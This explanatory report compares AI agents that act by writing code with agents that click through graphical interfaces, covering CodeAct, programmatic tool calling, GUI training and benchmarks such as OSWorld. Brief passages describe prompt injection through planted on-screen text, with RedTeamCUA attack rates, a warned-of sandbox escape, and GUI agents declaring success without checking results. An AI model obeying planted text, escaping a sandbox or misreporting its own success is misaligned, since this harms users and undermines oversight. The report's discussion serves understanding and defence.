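# Code versus Graphical Interfaces as the Action Space of AI Agents

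## What is the difference between acting through code and acting through a screen?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to take actions, reads the results and acts again until it has finished a task. For ordinary computer work, such as sorting files or editing a spreadsheet, it can act in two main ways. A code agent writes commands or short programs for the computer to run, then reads the text they return. A GUI agent operates the graphical user interface, which is the windows, menus and buttons that people use. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. A hybrid agent can do both within one task.

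The first agents built on language models mostly worked through an API, an interface that lets one program get data from another or trigger actions in it. Agents that operate the screen, such as OpenAI's Operator, came later, when models could interpret images, as Zhang, He and colleagues recount in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025). Researchers now also give office work to coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, although both were made for software development.

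The difference matters for judging AI risk. Coding tests are a convenient proxy for how much a system could do on its own, but if agents can do most computer work without programming, these tests may miss part of what they can do. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks and restricted some agents to the screen, with no code or shell commands. The best screen-only agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, so an agent can do a good deal of work without programming. But GPT-5.4 also powers one of the study's coding agents, so the result does not show that a model that programs badly could do the same.

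### The agent loop

Both kinds of agent run the same loop of observing the computer, choosing an action and executing it. The model only produces text, so software called a harness gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes how the harness intercepts the model's request, puts the result into a fixed format and adds it to the context, the running text from which the model produces its next action.

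*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a hybrid system, describes the loop in the usual mathematical form. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and draws an action aₜ from a probability distribution π(aₜ | Hₜ, G), called its policy. G is the user's goal in plain language, and Hₜ is the history (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The action space A is the set of all actions the agent can take in a single step.

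For a GUI agent, the action space A is a short list of mouse and keyboard operations. For an unrestricted code agent, A includes every program the model can write, and a single step can loop over ten thousand files. Step counts therefore measure different things for the two agents.

An agent never observes the whole state of the computer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025), by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, notes that the state includes every running process, while a screenshot may show only the application in front. Most research systems also take screenshots only after an action, so they can miss an email that arrives in between. In an example from Song and colleagues, a screen operator mistypes a value in a spreadsheet cell, scrolls down and stops. The final screenshot no longer shows that cell, so the planning model, which receives only the screenshot and a summary,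 cannot catch the mistake.

### One task, done both ways

Suppose a user has a workbook called orders.xlsx and wants the orders from the North region worth more than 1,000, saved as a new file called north_large.xlsx. Song and colleagues name this sort of job (filter a table, copy the results, save them separately) among the routine office tasks that GUI agents struggle with. In LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, a GUI agent might proceed like this:

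1. Click a cell inside the table. The next screenshot shows an outline around the cell.
2. Click the Data menu, then More Filters, then Standard Filter. A dialog appears with empty rows for conditions.
3. Open the first list of fields, choose Region, click the value box and type North.
4. In the second row choose AND, the field Amount and the sign >, each from its own drop-down list, then click the value box and type 1000. The dialog now shows both conditions.
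5. Click OK. The sheet shrinks to the matching orders, and the row numbers at the left skip.
6. Press Ctrl+A and Ctrl+C to copy the visible rows, Ctrl+N for an empty workbook and Ctrl+V to paste.
7. Press Ctrl+S, type the new name, open the list of file types, choose Excel, click Save and confirm the format. The title bar now reads north_large.xlsx.

That comes to 27 actions if none misses, and in the simplest design the harness returns a new screenshot after each. Most of the clicks also need grounding, which means the agent has to turn an intention such as "press OK" into a location on the screen. In *SCALECUA* (2026), the model gives that location on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and the harness rescales it to a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels. If a click lands one line too low in the list of fields, it picks the wrong column, and the agent can find out only by noticing the wrong name in a later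 screenshot.

A code agent would probably begin by printing the column names, since it has no picture of the sheet. Then it could run this:

```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_excel("orders.xlsx")
kept = orders[(orders["Region"] == "North") & (orders["Amount"] > 1000)]
kept.to_excel("north_large.xlsx", index=False)
print(len(orders), len(kept))
```

The agent gets text back. The harness in *CUA-Master* (2026), for example, returns a command's output, error stream and execution status. Here the output would be two numbers, say 812 for the orders in the old file and 64 for those in the new one. If the column is really called "Amount (EUR)", Python stops with an error that names the missing column, and the agent can correct the line and run it again. As a third action, a careful agent reads the new file back and prints its first rows.

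The code agent can also miss things. This script copies values but loses the colours, column widths and formulas, which the user may have cared about. Song and colleagues included an explicit instruction to preserve formatting in their programming agent's prompt. They also found that when code changes a file that is already open, the open window does not show the change, so their planning model has to have the file reopened before it can check the result on screen.

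Neither agent receives a signal that it has succeeded. A status of zero means that the script ran without an error, which it would also do with the wrong threshold. A new name in the title bar shows that a file exists, but reveals little about its contents. Zhou and colleagues read through failed runs and found GUI agents that went through a plausible sequence of operations and declared success without checking the saved file. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent ends a run with a "terminate" action that includes the agent's own verdict. This verdict is separate from the score, which comes from a final-state verifier, a program that inspects the resulting files or records and ignores the steps that led to them. In the example, the verifier would open north_large.xlsx and compare the rows with the right answer, whichever agent had produced them.

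Code is unusually well suited to filtering on several conditions. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that on phones, agents limited to shell commands beat GUI agents at this kind of filtering by about 41 percentage points on average. The result comes from a set of 45 tasks designed around the strengths of the command line. Code would be poorly suited to a task such as judging whether a slide looks crowded.

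### Notation and channel

The notation in which a model writes an action is distinct from the channel through which the action takes effect. For example, `pyautogui.click(412, 300)` is a line of Python that uses PyAutoGUI, a library for moving the mouse and pressing keys. The action is written as code but takes effect through the screen, as a click 412 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top.

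The same click can be written in different notations. Liu and colleagues record their agents' clicks as PyAutoGUI commands and convert them into JSON, a plain text format for names and values. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the command `pyautogui.click(960,540)` becomes an action called "left_click" with the coordinates 500 and 500 on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. When the trained model produces such JSON, an adapter turns it back into a mouse command.

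A request to run one predefined function with given arguments is usually called a structured tool call. For example, a model might issue a JSON request to run `send_email`, with an address and a message filled in. Sager and colleagues list this function among the ready-made actions that some researchers give their agents. The call is neither code nor a click, because the model doesn't write a program or move the mouse.

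An agent can use Python to operate a graphical interface or to bypass it. Sager and colleagues distinguish scripts that only click on page elements, using a browser-control library called Selenium, from scripts that call functions made for the task, such as one that inserts a rounded rectangle into a slide. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares models calling the same tools in Python, JSON and plain text, so it tests the notation for actions rather than whether the agent acts through code or a screen.

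An agent working through pixels acts at a point on the screen. An agent working through the accessibility tree, the text description of windows and controls that an operating system or browser offers to screen readers, can act on a control by name. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of hospital office work, agents with access to the tree pick a button by its identifier, while agents with only a screenshot must also work out where the button is. However, software does not always supply a good tree, and Sager and colleagues describe the one in Windows as often incomplete. Agents can also use the tree only for seeing, as in *DSAgentBench* (2026), where some receive it alongside the screenshot but still act by mouse and keyboard.

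The other two channels bypass the screen. The first is an API call, which runs a function that a program or service exposes. Agents increasingly make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets software offer predefined tools to AI models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of creating a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with the right access can do this in a single call, while a GUI agent has to open the calendar, fill in the fields and click to save. The last channel is the computer's files and operating system, which the spreadsheet script used.

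Some actions use both code and the screen. Liu and colleagues show three ways to do one job in ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules: ten actions through the menus and dialogs, one direct command, or three actions in which the agent clicks the program's command box, types the same command and presses Enter. In their "code action" for GRASS GIS, a mapping program, the agent issues one command, and hidden software types it into the console and presses the button. Zhang and colleagues describe similar commercial wrappers, in which a function such as `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)` runs a sequence of screen operations.

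A workable rule is that an agent acts through the screen if it must find the control itself. If a wrapper finds the control for it, the agent is acting through a command, though that command may fail when somebody redesigns the window.

### Where the kinds of agent fall

| Kind of agent | Usual notation | Channel | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI agent | JSON or Python | Pixels, sometimes the accessibility tree | A new screenshot, sometimes with the tree |
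| Terminal agent | Shell commands, Python | Files and operating system | Printed output, errors, status |
| Agent with structured tool calls | JSON | API, often through MCP | The function's reply |
| Hybrid agent | Any of these | The screen plus at least one other channel | A picture or text, depending on the action |

A terminal agent is a code agent that works through a command line, or CLI, and a filesystem. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks, the terminal agent is Claude Code, which may combine shell commands, Python scripts and a skill layer, a prepared set of commands for operating a given application. Something called a "CLI agent" can have a much narrower action space. Zhou and colleagues let their agent make changes only through the skill layer and application commands, and forbid it to edit the files directly. It could not use the spreadsheet script above, so its results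 provide little evidence of what unrestricted programming can do.

Agents that rely on structured tool calls don't fit neatly into the division between code and screen. They need no screenshot, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as choosing a function and filling in its parameters instead of writing a full program. They can do only what the available functions allow, so if nobody has provided a function for filtering orders, such an agent cannot filter them.

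Hybrid agents combine several rows of the table. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists clicks at screen coordinates alongside `cli_command`, which runs a shell command, and `api_call`, which calls an outside service. Another action, `ask_user`, requests missing information or permission before a sensitive step. Such an agent has to choose which channel to use at each step. In CoAct-1, a separate planning model makes this choice and assigns each subtask to either a programmer agent or a screen-operator agent, whereas in *CUA-Master* a single agent can switch between clicks and shell commands from one action to the next.

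## How does an agent act by writing code, and what does it gain?

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced the general form of the code agent with CodeAct (a different system from CoAct-1). In CodeAct, the model acts by writing Python, an interpreter runs it, and the output or error message becomes the next observation. Earlier projects had used model-written code to control robots and game characters, but they mostly relied on hand-written prompts and a fixed set of basic commands, and their agents struggled to adjust to the results of running the code.

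Many other agents of the time wrote each action as JSON or as text in a fixed format, and each action called one tool. To convert twelve prices into euros, such an agent took twelve actions, while a CodeAct agent could write one loop that called the conversion tool twelve times.

### What the CodeAct tests found

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments with 17 language models. The first used API-Bank, a set of tool-use problems, and required only one tool call at a time, so loops and stored values could not help. Each model wrote the call as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of formatted text. The call counted as correct if running it gave the same result as the reference call. Most models did about as well with Python as with the other formats, or somewhat better. Open-source models gained the most from Python and were consistently weakest with JSON. Closed models did fairly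 well with JSON, and Wang and colleagues suspect their developers had trained them on it.

The second experiment used a new benchmark, M3ToolEval, with 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. A typical task requires several calls to several tools. The models got no worked examples and at most ten turns, and their answers had to match the reference exactly. This time the models could write full Python programs. Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, including two ties. The best model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python and more than 7.5 with either alternative. The paper's headline claims of up to 20 points more success and up to 30% fewer actions match this model's results.

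Code's higher success rate explains part of the saving in turns, because a run normally continued to the tenth turn unless the model gave a correct answer earlier. If every failed run took all ten turns, GPT-4 averaged about 4 turns per solved task with Python and about 5.5 with the other formats. Code therefore seems to have saved turns on the solved tasks too, although GPT-4 did not solve the same tasks in every format.

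Weaker models benefited less reliably. No open-source model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and Claude Instant, a small closed model, did better with JSON (31.7%) than with Python (20.7%). These figures come from 82 tasks and models from 2022 and 2023, and are now out of date. However, code added little to single calls and much more to tasks that combined many, and developers' current advice on when to use code still reflects this pattern.

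### Where the advantage comes from

A loop can replace dozens of separate tool calls. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) illustrates this with the question of which members of a team exceeded their travel budget last quarter. If the model calls tools one at a time, it fetches a list of 20 people, makes 20 requests for their expenses and receives more than 2,000 expense items, which it has to add up itself. With what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script instead. In simplified form:

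```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

Anthropic's software turns each tool definition into a Python function that the model can call from a script it writes. The script runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system, and pauses whenever it needs a tool. The tool's reply goes to the script, and the model reads only what the script prints. In Anthropic's example, the script goes through expense data and prints only the two or three people over budget. The model reads one kilobyte instead of 200 and runs at least 19 fewer times.

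Code also passes data from one step to the next without the model rereading it. In a post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic describes a user who wants a meeting transcript copied from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With direct calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, first as the result of one call and then as the argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this can add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the model may make copying mistakes. A script stores the transcript in a variable and passes it to Salesforce unchanged.

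Another advantage of writing Python is that an agent can import existing packages, whereas somebody has to define each JSON tool in advance. In a demonstration by Wang and colleagues, a small model downloaded a table with one package, fitted a regression with a second and drew the charts with a third, although nobody had supplied any tools for the job. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang and colleagues make the related general point that an agent may be able to respond to more situations with a few tools it can combine freely than with many it can only call in rigid ways.

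Code also gives the agent error messages, like the one that named the missing column in the spreadsheet example. When Wang and colleagues trained their own CodeAct models, they selected example runs in which a model hit an error and later corrected it. Error messages help only if the model acts on them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes "feedback blindness", a tendency of language models to repeat an earlier plan regardless of what a tool has returned. The trained CodeAct models could also make up the content of a variable instead of printing it.

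Finally, models see a great deal of code in training, while developers have to create examples of a particular JSON format. The API-Bank experiment tested this advantage most directly and found a modest effect. This advantage may also be the least durable, since developers can train a model on any format, as the closed models' results with JSON suggest. The CodeAct paper demonstrates the use of existing software and error messages but includes no controlled comparisons for them, so it does not show how much either contributes.

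### Code execution in current products

Since 2025, developers have presented code mainly as a way to save tokens. MCP made it easy to connect an agent to hundreds of tools, but most harnesses load every tool's definition into the context at the start. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens of definitions for 58 tools from five services, and it has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

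The November 2025 post on code execution with MCP proposed presenting the tools as code files in folders. The agent lists the folders, opens the few files it needs and writes a program that uses them. It can also save intermediate results to a file, resume later and store working code as a function for future tasks. Later that month, Anthropic released programmatic tool calling in beta.

OpenAI followed in July 2026 with a feature of the same name, in which the model writes JavaScript. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), claims that the feature reduces tokens and trips through the model but gives no figure for it. The programs are much more restricted than a terminal agent's. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* explains that they cannot install packages, reach the network directly, use a general filesystem or keep state from one program to the next. They can affect the outside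 world only through tools that the developer has enabled. The model can use loops, conditions and stored values within a program, but most of the benefit of existing software depends on which tools the developer enables.

Software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and code libraries more effective. When OpenAI released its version, he suggested that it could help bridge the gap between MCP and a full terminal session.

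Others have measured the savings too. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes an open-source server that replaces separate tools with one, `run_python`. The analyst firm AIMultiple compared ordinary MCP calls with server-side code execution on web tasks. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes a result from Rogo, a customer that builds agents for financial research.

| Reported by | What changed | Effect on tokens |
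|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MCP tools presented as code files (worked example) | 150,000 to 2,000 |
| Anthropic | Programmatic tool calling on complex research tasks | 43,588 to 27,297 on average |
| OpenAI, quoting Rogo | Programmatic tool calling in financial research | 21% fewer input tokens |
| Red Hat | One Python tool in place of many definitions | 53% less token overhead |
| AIMultiple | Code execution in place of ordinary MCP calls | Input 770,852 to 165,496; output 4,345 to 9,585 |

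Anthropic's reduction from 150,000 to 2,000 tokens is the largest figure but the weakest evidence for code. It is an illustration, and the saving comes from loading only the tool definitions that the task requires, which an agent can do without writing programs. Anthropic's tool search feature finds definitions on demand for ordinary tool calls, and in the company's example it cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The 37% reduction from programmatic tool calling is better evidence because it comes from keeping intermediate results out of the context. Accuracy also rose in Anthropic's tests, from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal retrieval test, though Rogo reported only equal quality.

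Savings in tokens also overstate savings in money. In AIMultiple's test, the model wrote more than twice as much when it used code, because programs are longer than simple requests, and output usually costs more than input. At the launch prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the test would cost about $3.98 with ordinary calls and $1.12 with code. But OpenAI takes 90% off input that it has stored from an earlier request, and tool definitions that a harness resends at every turn would probably qualify. That discount could shrink the gap considerably.

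Both companies advise against code for some work. Anthropic expects little benefit for single calls, quick lookups with short replies, and tasks in which the model should reason about every intermediate result. OpenAI's *Model guidance* is stricter, advising against a program even for several calls that depend on one another unless code can reduce their results to something much smaller. For example, code is poorly suited to searching for an obscure fact, because each result may change what the agent should look for next.

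### Many small actions or a few large ones

Fewer actions also mean fewer chances to fail. If all n actions in a task must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that needs thirty clicks, each 99% reliable, would complete the task 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). An agent that needs only three scripts would complete it 86% of the time at 95% reliability per script (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), even though each script is five times as likely to fail as a click.

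These rates are assumptions for the example, and small changes to them affect the result. At 99.5% per click, the GUI agent also reaches 86%. If each script works only 90% of the time, the code agent falls to 73%.

Independence is a strong assumption too. An agent with the wrong window in front may miss ten clicks in a row, and an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably get every script wrong. When failures cluster like this, more runs have no failures, so the formula underestimates the success rate. In the extreme case, where all the failures fall in the same few runs, a task would succeed 99% of the time with thirty clicks and 95% with three scripts, making clicks more reliable than scripts, the opposite of the formula's ranking.

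The formula also leaves out recovery. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its failed actions, the chance that an action eventually succeeds rises from p to p + r(1 − p). The table applies this adjustment to the same two agents.

| Failures repaired | 30 clicks at 99% | 3 scripts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 86% |
| Half of them, for both agents | 86% | 93% |
| 80% of failed clicks, half of failed scripts | 94% | 93% |

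At these rates, the GUI agent matches the code agent when it leaves about half as large a share of its failures unrepaired. Whether it can depends on the kind of error, since a wrong threshold is harder to notice than a crashed script. The GUI agent's screenshots give it up to thirty chances to notice that something looks wrong.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* explains the difference through control theory. A system can correct deviations if it feeds its results back into its next action. Without this feedback, the deviations accumulate. While a long script runs, the model receives no feedback. The script can contain its own checks, such as stopping if a table is empty, but the model has to write a check for each fault in advance.

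### When one action changes a great deal

Code lets an agent do many steps in one action, which makes it efficient but also makes its mistakes larger. The budget script adds up every expense item without checking whether it was for travel. If an employee's records also include a laptop, the script may report that employee even though they kept within the travel limit, and the printed line will show only a name and two amounts. A model that read the items one by one might have noticed the laptop. If the script also emailed each reported employee's manager, a single action could send several false accusations.

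Some actions that an agent takes through code cannot be undone. The agent can't take back a message it has sent, and a shell command that deletes a folder usually bypasses the recycle bin, so the user can't restore the folder from there. Trying to recover from a failure can also add to the damage. If a script stops after 120 of 200 payments and the agent runs it again from the start, 120 people may be paid twice. OpenAI therefore advises developers to design tools so that repeating a call does not repeat its effect.

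A user watching a GUI agent can see it open a menu or fill in a form, and may have time to stop it before it presses Send. A script can finish before the user has read its first line, and many users cannot read code. But clicks can also be irreversible, and few people will watch a long series of them closely. A script exists as text before it runs, so a programmer or another program can inspect it, test it on a copy of the data and keep it as a record.

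Developers can limit the damage without giving up code. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, though Anthropic notes that it adds work and security concerns that direct tool calls avoid. Wang and colleagues warned in the CodeAct paper that, in the worst case, an agent free to run code might break out of its sandbox and launch a cyberattack. Developers can also require approval for individual calls inside a program. OpenAI's version can pause until a person approves a call to an MCP tool, and OpenAI tells developers to check the permissions for every call, regardless of who or what made it.

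For changes to outside systems, OpenAI goes further and recommends direct tool calls by default, to keep "a clear authorization boundary". Under its guidance for GPT-5.6, the agent should also ask for confirmation before purchases, destructive actions and changes to outside systems, but can read files and run tests freely. Writing code therefore still saves calls when the task is mostly reading and calculating, such as finding out who exceeded a budget. A job of 200 changes to customer records would again need 200 separate calls, unless the user is willing to approve them as a batch.

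## How does an agent act through screenshots and clicks, and how well?

A GUI agent would make 200 changes to customer records by opening each record, clicking a field and typing. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent GUI agent of the same name. Alibaba's Qwen Team built it with XLANG Lab, the group that maintains OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents. The agent works from screenshots alone, with no accessibility tree, page code or shell tool.

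### From screenshot to click

One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model with the task and the history so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning, for instance that the Save As dialog is open and the file name is right.
3. The model writes an action, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates.
4. The harness converts the coordinates to pixels and triggers the click.
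5. The harness gives the program time to respond, then captures a new screenshot.

Qwen-CUA has a fairly typical set of basic actions, or primitives:

| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Mouse | Move, click (left, right or middle), double-click, triple-click, drag, press or release the left button, scroll |
| Keyboard | Type text, press a key or combination, hold or release a key |
| Control | Take a screenshot, wait, ask the user, end the task as a success or failure |

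Other operations are combinations of these. To select three non-adjacent files, the agent holds down Ctrl, clicks each file and releases the key. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier web agents often had no way to right-click or to click with Ctrl held down, so they could not do some tasks however good the model was.

Scaled coordinates limit how precise grounding can be. On the 1,000 by 1,000 grid from the earlier examples, one horizontal step covers about two pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. This is precise enough for a button but may be too coarse for a slider.

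Models that are bad at predicting coordinates can use numbered labels instead, a method called Set-of-Marks. *WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used a script to draw a number on each clickable element of a web page, so that the model only had to name the number. When Xie and colleagues tried the method on desktops, GPT-4V did slightly worse with the labels than with a plain screenshot and the accessibility tree. They suspected that the labels cluttered busy screens such as spreadsheets, where every cell gets a box. Some tasks also require a particular point inside an element, which a label cannot specify.

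Some agents return several actions in one turn, and the harness runs them in order before it takes the next screenshot. To fill in a form, for example, the model can click the first field, type a name, press Tab and type an address. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this batching saves on 50 OSWorld tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at "xhigh" reasoning effort, scored 91.6% with or without batching, but limiting it to one action per turn raised the average time per task from 127 to 183 seconds. The drawback, as with a long script, is that the model gets no feedback until the batch ends. If the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the name and address may end up in the dialog.

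### How developers train a GUI agent

People publish far fewer recordings of their clicks than programs, so developers have to produce much of the training data for GUI agents themselves.

Developers often start training these agents on human demonstrations. For Qwen-CUA, annotators carried out whole jobs on desktops filled with a user's files and history, and in specialist programs such as Blender, a 3D modelling tool. The recordings contained screenshots and actions but no detailed reasoning, so a language model wrote the reasoning afterwards, and the developers filtered out passages that didn't fit the screen or the action. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributed the success of the leading models in mid-2025 mainly to large collections of human recordings.

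Because demonstrations are expensive, developers also use synthetic trajectories, which are runs produced by other models. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 168 successful runs that people had checked. In each run, GPT-5.1 picked three to five moments when the screen showed something new, such as a newly opened panel, and proposed other tasks that could start there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out these tasks, and another model judged which runs had succeeded. This produced 1,777 more runs at $0.47 each. Training on them raised a small model's score on unseen OSWorld tasks from 16.8% to 20.6%. But when annotators checked 100 of the accepted runs, they disagreed with the model's judgment on 13, mostly in borderline cases.

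*AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026) went further and created training steps without running any software. A planning model chooses an action and describes its visible effect, and an image generator edits the current screenshot to show that effect. Training on 79,266 of these steps raised one model's score from 33.0% to 40.8% on OSWorld, and from 14.0% to 32.2% on a test with scientific software. A model can evidently learn something about real programs from generated screenshots. However, with no software running, there are no files for a final-state verifier to inspect.

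Real results are essential for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The Qwen-CUA team built about 40,000 tasks, each with a starting state that the system can restore and a program that scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The model attempts a task many times, and training uses 16 valid runs. Run i, with reward rᵢ, receives an "advantage":

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

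Here r̄ is the average reward of the 16 runs, σ is their standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four runs succeed and twelve fail, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the model's reasoning and actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely.

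If all 16 runs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Before this stage, the developers therefore had the model try each task eight times and kept only the tasks it solved at least once but not every time. *SCALECUA* describes a similar method that adjusts, during training, how often each task comes up, so that the model practises at the limit of its ability.

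Scoring only the final state lets the agent find its own route, but every action in a run shares the same advantage, so training reinforces a misplaced click in a successful run as much as the clicks that solved the task. A verifier can also miss side effects. The people who checked the starting runs for *ANCHOR* looked for deleted files and changed settings, which a program would detect only if someone had written a check for them.

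In Qwen-CUA's last round of training, reinforcement learning raised its score on held-out tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%. This took 512 graphics processors about five days. The model could already do most of these tasks before that round, so its ability on them probably comes mostly from demonstrations and other earlier training.

### What goes wrong, and what it costs

Misplaced clicks were a main reason agents performed poorly in 2024, when Xie and colleagues found that models often could not give precise coordinates. Precision is still hard in tasks that involve dragging or matching pixels. Some errors come instead from the tools that pass the model's actions to the computer. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test program that records the mouse and keyboard input it receives, and found that several widely used tools passed on some actions incorrectly.

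An agent may also not know where a control is or how it works. It can look for a setting by opening one menu after another, as a person would, but each look normally requires a screenshot and a call to the model. Aggarwal and colleagues observed Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at its lowest reasoning setting, repeatedly trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of the typing action. With more reasoning, the model needed 32.5 calls per task instead of 56, and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds even though it generated more text.

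*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes two common patterns of failure. In a stall, the agent repeats actions that have no effect. In silent drift, it opens the wrong page or picks the wrong setting and carries on sensibly from there, often until it declares the task done. For two small models, failed runs were 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones, so failures account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Wei, Ni and colleagues had a small model do the routine steps and called a larger one when a monitor detected a stall or a checkpoint failed inspection. This cut costs by up to 74.6% compared with using the large model throughout, with similar success.

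Keeping screenshots in the context also uses many tokens. If the harness resends every earlier screenshot at each turn, turn t carries t images, and a run of T turns makes the model process T(T + 1)/2 images, or 820 for 40 turns. Thomas and colleagues note that one image can take up thousands of tokens, so they gave their models only the previous two observations. This uses fewer tokens, but the agent can no longer see anything from before those two observations.

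Qwen-CUA keeps up to 20 screenshots. When there are 21, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a short placeholder but keeps the text of the reasoning and actions. Over 40 turns, the model processes 520 images instead of 820. Removing ten at once also leaves the beginning of the request unchanged for the next ten turns, so the server can reuse its earlier computation.

Speed used to be a serious weakness. Wei, Ni and colleagues cite tests on realistic work in which runs took tens of minutes and could cost more than a dollar. The newest models are much faster on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 90 seconds per OSWorld task. At its "xhigh" setting it averaged 127 seconds and cost $0.71 per task, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort took about the same time and cost $0.11. The students who tried the original OSWorld tasks in 2024 took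 a median of 112 seconds. The task sets differ, but the fastest agents now seem to work about as fast as a person who is new to the software.

The screen can also change after the harness has captured it. A standard harness takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, which usually gives a menu time to open. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to less than 30 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 90 seconds to 99. In one case, it opened the Save As dialog, received a screenshot from before the dialog appeared, and did not request another until 5.8 seconds later. The model could have waited a tenth of a second for the dialog, but its developers had apparently not trained it for such a fast connection.

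The screen can also show text planted to mislead the agent, such as a message telling it to send a file elsewhere. Code agents face this danger too, since they also read untrusted text. *Qwen-CUA* reports that on RedTeamCUA, a test of such attacks, the attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time against its own agent, 15.6% against GPT-5.5 and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also completed the most tasks, which suggests that training can greatly reduce the danger without making an agent less useful.

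### WebGames and OSWorld

WebGames tests individual skills separately in more than 50 small browser challenges, such as dragging a slider, uploading a file or playing a simple arcade game. Thomas and colleagues recruited 20 people in the United Kingdom who described themselves as confident web users. They averaged 95.7%, and several got everything right. The best general model in February 2025, GPT-4o, scored 41.2%. Claude scored 35.3%, partly because of its safety training, which led it to refuse to tick a box confirming that it was human in one challenge.

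In November 2025, *Building Browser Agents* reported an agent that completed 45 of 53 challenges, about 85%. Five of its eight failures required exact positioning, telling similar colours apart or copying a visual pattern. The agent had an extensive set of browser tools, so its score does not measure clicking alone. The result also predates the models that now lead on OSWorld, and the gap to humans may have narrowed since.

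OSWorld is closer to office work. Its 369 tasks, many of them drawn from forums and tutorials, run on a real Ubuntu desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. About a quarter involve more than one program, and 30 are impossible, in which case the correct response is to say so. A verifier scores each task by checking the desktop's final state.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified after working through about 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some verifiers rejected correct answers. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and the verifier had to accept both ways of treating the empty line between them.

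| Reported | Agent | Score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision, screenshots only | 5.8% | Original OSWorld |
| 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree only | 12.2% | Original OSWorld |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | OSWorld-Verified |
| July 2025 | CoAct-1, which also runs code | 60.8% | OSWorld-Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified |
| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA | 86.2% | OSWorld-Verified |
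| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA-Max, a larger version | 87.6% | OSWorld-Verified |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.6% | 50 selected tasks |

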